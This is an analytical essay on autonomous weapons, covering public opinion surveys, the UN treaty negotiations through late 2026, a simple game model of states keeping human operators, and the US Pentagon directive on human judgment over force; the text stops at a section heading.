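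Some evidence suggests that people still oppose autonomous weapons after hearing arguments on both sides. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking their opinion. In its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty banning these weapons convincing, including the argument that a ban could give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74 per cent of the 1,202 respondents wanted the United States to work for a ban enforced by an international agency, down from 81 per cent in March 2024.

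### Nine countries in 2026

Polls that ask only about killer robots cannot show whether people dislike autonomous killing in particular or military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked about both. Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Quotas matched each sample to the country's internet users by age, sex and region, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

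Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table lists the three non-lethal uses first, then the three lethal ones, and the machine's role grows within each group. Each rating is the average of the nine national means.

| Use of AI | What is left to a person | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Deciding what to do with the analysis | 5.27 |
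| Recommending evacuation routes during a battle | Choosing the route | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that jam enemy communications | Nothing mentioned | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Deciding whether to strike | 5.05 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | Deciding whether to attack | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units | Nothing | 4.51 |

People in every country rated the lethal uses lower on average than the others, but most of that gap comes from the last row. Respondents found it almost as appropriate for AI to pick targets for air strikes as to jam a radio. Ratings fall by about 0.4 points when AI carries out attacks instead of suggesting them, but barely fall at the corresponding step among the non-lethal uses. However, the six uses differ in the task, such as jamming a radio or planning an evacuation, as well as in the person's role. A cleaner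 test would describe the same strike twice, once with an operator's approval and once without.

These ratings suggest that public pressure does much more to preserve a person's final approval than to protect the quality of the decision. An army that let software find and identify every target would face little objection as long as a person approved the attack. Campaigners for meaningful human control want more than the public appears to demand.

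The same respondents also rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. Their answers seem inconsistent with their ratings of the autonomous weapon.

| Country | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units by itself | "Never" without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
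| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Only the British rated the autonomous weapon below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would be correct for a scale starting at 0.) Spaniards rated the weapon 4.87, even though they agreed almost as strongly as anyone that machines should never decide about life and death, as this weapon does.

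Part of the explanation may be that the question described a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Some respondents may have pictured something like the Phalanx gun, and nothing in the question suggested civilians. Jungherr and his co-authors expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Missing answers also matter, because people with strong moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, against 6.6 per cent in China. It is also easy to agree with a principle when the answer has no consequences. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, Spaniards opposed autonomous weapons by 65 per cent to 19. Either the change in wording or the war in Ukraine could explain the difference between that result and the 2026 rating.

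General attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of approval. Among people who gave similar answers to the other questions, each extra point on a seven-point scale rating AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses. Each extra point of hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had no visible effect on attitudes to the six uses together. It did lower ratings of the autonomous weapon, but only by about a quarter as much as seeing AI as beneficial raised them.

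If so, s, the penalty that social pressure puts on removing the human, depends partly on people's experience of AI outside the military, which campaigners and generals hardly influence. A few years of helpful medical software and popular chatbots could make people more relaxed about AI in weapons, and mass unemployment might do the opposite. The survey cannot show that attitudes would shift this way, because it measured everyone only once and found only correlations. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think it would be unsafe for their own country to leave a dangerous technology to others.

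Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support lay between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI, but each extra point of distrust added only about a twentieth of a point of support. None of the nine countries surveyed was fighting for survival, and the survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more immediate reasons to care whether a weapon works.

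### Changing the facts about the weapon

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so that a difference in the answers must come from the wording. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two such experiments, which varied what Americans heard about autonomous weapons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, support ranged from 41 per cent when the weapons were for offensive use and worked no better than the alternatives to 61 per cent when they would protect American troops and work better. This comparison changes both purpose and effectiveness, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

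The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found about 55 per cent of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, challenged the newer results in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). The argument mattered because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience forbids. A lawyer might reasonably care most about people's moral view of the weapon before they hear how useful it is. A general who wants to know what the public will tolerate during a war should care more about Horowitz's answers, because the government will then be telling people how useful the weapon is.

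Errors seem to matter even more than usefulness. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans whether they would prefer a commander to use a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one in a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. The five versions of the scenario varied each drone's risk of misidentifying its target and whether officers would be responsible for civilian deaths.

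Most respondents were clearly averse to the autonomous drone at first, but preferences shifted quickly and substantially towards it when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling respondents that commanders would be responsible made no detectable difference. A follow-up survey of the same people found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Accountability and dignity, the two arguments that philosophers have developed most carefully, therefore influenced these Americans less than which drone makes fewer mistakes.

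A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China produced a similar result. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that information about the risk of misidentification changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, as expected from the nine-country study.

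A choice between two drones may exaggerate the shift, because it leaves out a third option, a more accurate machine checked by a person. Quinnipiac University (2026) offered Americans that option for medical scans. Even if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 81 per cent would want to rely on both together, and only 3 per cent on the AI alone. Some of those who chose the more accurate autonomous drone might likewise have preferred to add an operator. An army can offer that combination only while its radio link isn't jammed.

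The review describes a 2024 study by Arai and Matsumoto in which Japanese respondents showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones, though they cared more about protecting civilians than about protecting soldiers.

### What happens to the objection in a war

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes toward autonomous weapons depends on whether those attitudes are moral convictions and whether people object to the weapons themselves or to their expected results. If someone opposes the weapons because they make too many mistakes, or because the country doesn't need them, that opposition depends on facts that can change. War changes several of these facts at once. The enemy may field autonomous weapons first, soldiers die in numbers that people notice, and the weapons acquire a combat record.

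The Ipsos figures allow a rough guess at the numbers. Let m be the share of the public whose objection is unconditional, k the share whose objection is conditional, and q the fraction of the second group that changes its mind in a war. Opposition is then

m + k(1 − q).

If everyone who gave the moral reason would stick to it, m, the share who would object regardless, is about 40 per cent, and k, the share whose opposition is conditional, is about 21 per cent. The majority against autonomous weapons disappears once slightly more than half of the conditional opponents change their minds. Even if they all did, two people in five would still object, which might be enough to bring down a coalition government. But 40 per cent is probably too high an estimate of m, because in the nine-country ratings many people endorsed an absolute rule and then found an exception to it fairly acceptable.

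Better software can weaken both the military and the social reasons for keeping humans in control. It lowers v, the military value of the human decision, because it leaves fewer mistakes to catch. The experiments imply that s falls too, because many people object to the mistakes more than to the missing human. In the invented example of the armed drones, the operators cost the army c = 10 units a month while the radio links were clear. Suppose better software leaves one mistake a month to catch, so that v is 5. If s is still 25, v + s is 30 and the army keeps the operators. If voters who have seen the machine's record care so little that s falls to 4, v + s is 9 and the army removes the operators, even though the radio links are still clear.

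If a machine killed a busload of civilians early in a war, it would confirm what conditional opponents already feared, and some supporters would probably join them. In ITIF's poll, 75 per cent said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Many of these people may be judging present technology, and a few well-publicised successes or failures could change that judgment.

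### Sparing one's own soldiers

Governments also face pressure from casualty aversion, the public's reluctance to accept deaths among its own troops, and robots offer them a way to reduce that pressure. Walsh's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* used survey experiments to study how combat drones affect Americans' support for military action, and found important but complex effects. Horowitz's result is more directly relevant, because support was highest in the version of his question in which autonomous weapons protected American troops.

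Casualty aversion gives people a reason to support using robots, but not autonomous ones, as long as remote operators can control the robots by radio. If jamming breaks the radio link, commanders may have to choose between sending an autonomous drone and sending an infantry company. Families who would have objected to the drone on principle may feel differently if their sons are in the company. Armies face a similar choice when operators work within range of enemy artillery, because having each operator oversee more drones puts fewer operators at risk.

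This pressure reduces s. In the example of the jammed drones, where v was 30 and c was 45, an ally's threat worth 25 units kept the operators in place. If public anger over casualties that autonomous drones could have prevented is worth 12 units, s falls to 13 and v + s to 43, which is less than c, so the same threat no longer keeps them there.

The strength of casualty aversion in a particular war is harder to predict. A government fighting abroad by choice may lose support with each death, while people defending their own towns often accept very heavy losses. But an army defending its own territory is likely to run short of soldiers, which gives it a military reason to want autonomous weapons even if the public will tolerate more deaths.

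### What soldiers think

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the forces opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, even though such weapons could take risks in their place. That last result calls for caution because only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a national survey of a thousand people would include five or six of them unless the pollster looked for more.

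Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show whether soldiers are defending the honour of their profession or judging the machines to be unreliable. Some, such as drone operators, may also want to keep their jobs.

The experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggests a way to separate these motives. Researchers could offer officers an autonomous drone that misidentifies fewer targets and hits fewer friendly troops than a piloted one. Officers who then dropped their objection to autonomy would have been worried about reliability, while those who still insisted on an operator would be following a norm or protecting a job. Asking about weapons operated by another service would also help, since an army officer has less professional interest in who controls the navy's drones.

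The American army's experience with Patriot suggests that soldiers' acceptance of automation depends on its reliability, at least against aircraft and missiles. Officers embraced the automatic mode after 1991 and restricted it after the deaths of 2003. It is less certain that soldiers would be as flexible about a machine that targets infantry, because some may feel that military honour requires a personal decision to kill someone, which nobody feels about shooting down a missile.

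Officers' reluctance also depends partly on the public. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found experimentally that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending the use of force. An officer who advises against an autonomous weapon may therefore have no objection of her own but expect public criticism. In that case social pressure could stop a proposal before any politician hears of it, and would leave little trace.

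### Whether opinion changes policy

Governments have often ignored these majorities. The Program for Public Consultation found 81 per cent of Americans in favour of a treaty ban in 2024, but the US government still opposed one in the summer of 2025. South Koreans were among the most opposed in the 2018 Ipsos poll, yet *Algorithmic Aversion?* lists their country among the leading developers of autonomous military technology. People who oppose a weapon in polls rarely choose a party because of it.

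Many people have hardly thought about the subject. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 56 per cent of ITIF's respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12 per cent had heard a lot. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The largest group, 41 per cent, would negotiate limits or safeguards, and 31 per cent were unsure. Only 12 per cent would force the company to allow those uses, though another 16 per cent would ban it from doing business in the country.

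Other polls also found more sympathy for the companies than for compulsion. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that 42 per cent of voters thought a company should decide how its technology is used, whatever the military wants, while 23 per cent preferred a compromise. A poll of likely voters by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) found that 53 per cent opposed giving the government power to compel unrestricted military access. These results might make a company more confident about refusing a contract, but they do not show that a president would lose votes by punishing it.

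Public opinion can influence politicians even when it doesn't decide elections, because they try to guess which decisions will hurt them later. Chu and Recchia (2022) found experimentally that showing politicians public opinion data on a foreign policy question changed their own views. A minister who reads that 79 per cent want a human to make the final decision may keep the operator to guard against a scandal, even if few voters are thinking about the issue. Fear of a scandal probably explains any caution better than the polls themselves do, and it is greatest where a mistake could easily be traced to the machine.

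Party loyalty makes the public's resistance less dependable. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, polling by Frankovic and colleagues found that a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision while a majority of Republicans opposed it. Support for human control of lethal force has so far been equal in both parties, but they were already divided over the dispute with Anthropic. Among people who had heard of it, 57 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans thought the Republican administration was overreaching by penalising the company. A government that removed human approval during a war could expect many of its own voters to defend the decision, including some who had previously said that a human should always decide.

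## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Campaigners have spent thirteen years trying to turn public unease about autonomous weapons into a treaty. Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That year Christof Heyns warned the UN Human Rights Council about such weapons, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss them. The CCW was an obvious place to start because its members had already banned blinding lasers. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016.

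In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They did not specify how much human control is needed. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations, and should not deploy any that cannot comply with the law. Neither the principles nor the conclusions were binding. Human Rights Watch had already called for governments to negotiate elsewhere after nearly a decade "with no tangible results" (Common Dreams, 2022).

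### One objection is enough

The CCW adopts new rules only if none of its 128 members objects, so states that want stronger rules must accept wording weak enough for the most reluctant member or get nothing. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is right for limits on particular weapons, though members agreed a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions.

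The rule's defenders answer that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Japan and South Korea both stressed this at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Africa wanted treaty negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum.

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to CIVICUS Lens, a website about civil society. The resolution led to talks in New York in May 2025, where delegates could discuss ethics and human rights as well as the law of war. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a call to negotiate an instrument.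 The Turkish news site Anews cites an ICRC count of 163 states in favour.

Far fewer states had said they were ready to begin negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 of them in September 2025. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the figure at 76 in September 2026, including 70 CCW members, just over half the total. Some governments that vote for a treaty in New York may never have sent anyone to Geneva to call for one. Others may like the aim but not want to offend a powerful ally by pressing for it.

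### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty propose two tiers, a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the others. In Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the ban covers weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if their operators understood them, could intervene, and kept them within limits of place, time and target. A general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force would cover technology the drafters had not foreseen.

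The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes similar limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The rest could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays a military objective, but a bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops may be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it.

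The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people partly on legal grounds. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its proposal would still allow the Phalanx gun but would ban South Korea's sentry gun if it can fire by itself.

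The expert group's drafts kept the two tiers but put much less in the first. They prohibited using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Existing law already requires states to avoid both. The ICRC accepted the July 2026 draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted its own two provisions added so that the result would do more than repeat existing law.

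### The wording on human control

The expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The table compares the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with what delegates and observers reported about the final text of September 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
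| What the human role must secure | Compliance with international law, especially humanitarian law | Compliance with international humanitarian law |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| A weapon that changes its own mission | Should not make significant changes without a person | France listed such limits among the missing elements |

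In the December text, "human" described both judgement and control. After the word order changed in the September text, a lawyer could argue that "human" described only judgement, and that limits written into the software counted as control. Human Rights Watch still reads the text as requiring human control. Italy pointed out that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. At the March session, the American delegation had reportedly opposed the term "human control" altogether and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

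The drafts gained some safeguards and later lost them. By July 2026 the text also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these words appear in the December version, and all four were gone by September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The diplomats also removed a provision for a person to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

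The group agreed to describe autonomous weapons by what they can do, which made this part stronger than campaigners might have feared. It did not adopt proposals based on what makers designed the weapons for, and so avoided the loophole in the blinding laser ban. A drone therefore counts even if its maker calls its autonomous mode a backup. In den Bosch explained that a weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and let it choose among them. The case is different if people have themselves identified a particular formation for it to attack. An order to destroy "those six tanks" therefore differs from an order to destroy any tank in the valley, which is close to the distinction Article 36 made in its dispute with Heller.

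### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. According to Khaama Press, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States suggested negotiating over five years and that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures.

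The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Its members gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument by consensus and to recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group's previous task had been to formulate "elements of an instrument". It will now draft a whole document, but that document could still be a non-binding political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

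Press accounts differ on how much responsibility Russia and the United States bear for this result. Cyprus Mail lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach, though it attributes the weakened outcome to Russia. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, reports that Russia led the resistance and that diplomats accused it of obstructing the talks in bad faith, while American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. Russia's objection on the first day to observers such as the European Union had forced members to meet informally. Russia later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

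The American delegation was evidently more cooperative in November, but in September it and the Russian delegation had cut safeguards from the text. It is also unclear what the United States would have done alone, because under the consensus rule, Russia's refusal of a treaty mandate meant that the United States never had to choose between accepting one and blocking it.

The position of several American allies is unclear too. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea as opponents of a binding law, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. "Opponent" seems too strong for France, which said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Türkiye was clearer, saying before it joined the September consensus that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one.

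### The case against a treaty

Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to bomb a market commits the same crime as one who sends a pilot, and if the drone cannot tell a market from a barracks, the law already forbids launching it there. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to choose its form. But states and lawyers disagree about what existing law requires of a person, as Article 36 and Heller do. Austria argued for a treaty partly to avoid a "myriad of national approaches".

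Other states argue that it is too soon to set rules. India warned against stigmatising a technology that is changing quickly and against impeding legitimate research. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The lack of an agreed definition became a weaker reason for delay in September, when the American delegate praised the new definition as flexible and clear. It is still hard to decide when modifications need review. Software updates might change what a drone recognises as a truck every few weeks. A full review each time could leave soldiers with obsolete software, but having no review would make the original approval meaningless.

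Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This is Arkin's argument, and if it is correct, a ban on accurate weapons could lead to more deaths. But it is not a reason to oppose requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable. The states that removed those words could answer that existing law does not use them, and that software trained on data might outperform soldiers even when nobody can explain a particular choice. That is a fair objection to requiring explainability but a poor one to requiring reliability, since nobody can trust a weapon to spare civilians if it works only some of the time.

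### Two states that would both prefer restraint

A state might sincerely want everyone to keep humans in control but refuse to commit to it because it fears its rival will cheat. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to keep operators who approve every drone strike. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B keeps its operators | B removes its operators |
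|---|---|---|
| A keeps its operators | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A removes its operators | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both keep their operators, perhaps because neither has to fear a war that begins with a software error. If A knows that B will keep its operators, A should keep its own, since 4 is better than 3. If A knows that B will remove them, A should follow, since 2 is better than 0. Let r be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will keep its operators. A keeps its own if

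4r > 3r + 2(1 − r),

which means that r must be above two-thirds. At even odds A removes its operators, and so does B if it reasons in the same way. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 4.

Outside pressure lowers the confidence a state needs to keep its human operators. If allies, courts or voters impose a penalty s on a state that removes its operators, A keeps them when r, its confidence that the enemy keeps its own, is above (2 − s)/3. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold from two-thirds to one-third. If A is certain that the enemy has already removed its operators, it keeps its own only if s is above 2.

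It is harder for A to be confident of restraint when it has several rivals. If A has two rivals, thinks each is 80 per cent likely to show restraint, and believes they decide independently, it should put the chance that both will at 64 per cent. That is just below the threshold, assuming one cheat would do as much damage as two.

The game changes if the first state to remove its operators gains a decisive advantage. Suppose removing them alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state would then remove its operators whatever it expected the other to do, because 5 is better than 4 and 2 is better than 0. Trust no longer helps, and mutual restraint is stable only if s is above 1. A sentry gun watching for slow-moving infiltrators probably fits the first version of the game, since its owner gains little by removing the soldier. Drones on a heavily jammed front may fit the second. States that disagree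 about a treaty may also disagree about which version describes their situation.

### Checking what a drone's software does

Verification could raise r by letting each state check on the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's approval, and an inspector who checks the installed version learns little about what the drone will be running a few days later.

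Reading the code would not settle the matter either, because software trained on data stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, which do not plainly show what it will attack. States also have a serious reason to refuse access, since an enemy who understands how a weapon recognises tanks can design a decoy to fool it. Türkiye said explicitly in September that nobody should read the expert group's report as requiring states to share source code or training data. The December draft relied on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and made the exchange of practices voluntary.

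Outsiders could look for indirect evidence of whether people control each strike. An army that flies 5,000 attack drones at once with 200 trained operators is unlikely to have a person judging each strike. A drone that hits a moving vehicle after jamming has cut every radio link must be steering itself, though a person may have chosen the vehicle before the link failed.

Sealed records might do more to show that a person approved an attack. Each time an operator approved one, the drone's control station would record the time, the picture on the screen and the operator's decision. It would then send an international body only a short digital fingerprint computed from the record. If another state later alleged an autonomous attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint to detect any later alteration. The army would not have to disclose its other operations.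 But it could keep some drones outside the system, and a record of someone pressing a button does not prove that the person exercised judgment.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspections, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could also last without them. But armies had much less to gain from breaking the laser ban than they would from breaking such a treaty.

### What governments have done differently

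The talks have changed what governments say. In 2013 they had no common description of an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 the members of the CCW, including Russia, accepted one by consensus and agreed that lawful use requires control and human judgment. A government that later defends an attack carried out without control or human judgment will have to explain why its delegation accepted that wording.

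Changes in what armies do are much harder to find. No government has publicly cancelled an autonomous weapon because of these talks, whereas the laser ban ended an American programme. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports that forces already use such weapons. But both restraint and violations would be difficult to see if armies kept them quiet. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

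The dispute over the September text suggests that the powers which opposed a treaty expected the text's wording to matter. According to the Washington Post, the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries brought. Armies want reliable weapons for their own reasons, so promising to build them should have been easy. The two governments may have objected to letting outsiders judge whether they had kept that promise. But careful lawyers routinely strike out vague words, so this is only modest evidence that social pressure was already affecting military plans.

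Some observers and former military officials now suggest negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did over landmines. The seven states that proposed negotiations in November could start without Russia or the United States, but their treaty would not bind either country. It could still affect countries that sell drones, because members might refuse to buy drones that can select and attack targets on their own. If members used the expert group's description, a manufacturer would have to show that the buyer could not switch on a drone's autonomous mode, not just deliver the drone with that mode switched off.

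## The United States rule on human judgment, 2012 to 2026

The United States has resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it adopted its own written rule before the treaty talks began. On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, an internal order on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The directive binds the armed forces, but the Pentagon's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

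### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if a person watches it and can stop it.

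The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The expert group in Geneva made the same distinction in 2026. The 2012 definition, as quoted at the time by FAS, a scientists' policy group, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change has no obvious effect.

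The table applies the definitions and exemptions to invented cases. The last column shows whether each weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials.

| Use of the weapon | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a tank on a screen and a missile steers itself there | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software lists ten trucks and an operator approves an attack on each | Semi-autonomous | No |
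| A drone searches a valley for one model of tank and attacks any it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| A gun at a base fires at people near the fence while a soldier watches | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| A mine explodes under a passing vehicle | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon whose software lists targets for an operator to approve therefore needs no senior approval, even if the operator gives each target little thought. The directive requires clear displays and trained operators for semi-autonomous weapons, which should reduce automation bias. But it excludes systems that are not weapons, so a separate targeting program may not be covered.

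### Why the rule does not require a human in the loop

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" cannot mean that a person approves each attack, because the directive permits autonomous weapons. If every attack needed approval, senior officials would have no autonomous weapons to consider. The rule doesn't always require a human on the loop either, since the definition of autonomous weapons covers more than supervised ones.

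The requirement covers a weapon's design and its planned use. Suppose a commander releases twenty drones to hunt rocket launchers over an empty plain for half an hour. She has judged the type of target, the terrain and the duration, and each drone may then select a target without her. Officials could find that level of judgment appropriate over the plain but not over a town. Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", while the American wording refers to "the use of force", which can mean one shot or a whole operation.

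The directive requires that, after launch, a weapon complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. This resembles Article 36's concern with area and duration, but the directive sets no maximum for either.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. There is a good military reason for the vagueness. A crew facing a missile has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. But it also allows the Pentagon to accept less human judgment over time without changing the rule's wording.

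### Senior review and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. These officials check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and things it should not hit, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the second approval, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

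A large change to the software, the targets or the setting requires a new review. Unless an exemption applies, so does adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon, even if the maker calls that mode a backup. Field commanders need approval to make such a modification.

The exemptions reflect the history of air defence. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles from sudden or mass attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt.

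Finally, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver leaves in place the separate legal review and the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But it lets a commander obtain an autonomous weapon without this review when c, the military disadvantage of keeping the human, is likely to be highest. Lawmakers have written notification requirements for such waivers, which AGORA reproduces in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Notification would at least raise the chance that outsiders learn of a waiver.

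The review mostly delays the removal of a human rather than preventing it. In the invented example of the jammed drones, the operators' decisions were worth 30 units a month to the army but lost it 45, so removing the operators would gain it 15 units a month. A ten-month review would delay that gain, a one-time loss of 150 units. If an ally threatened a penalty worth 25 units a month, the penalty would exceed the gain every month, and the army would keep the operators for as long as the threat lasted.

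### Why the Pentagon wrote it

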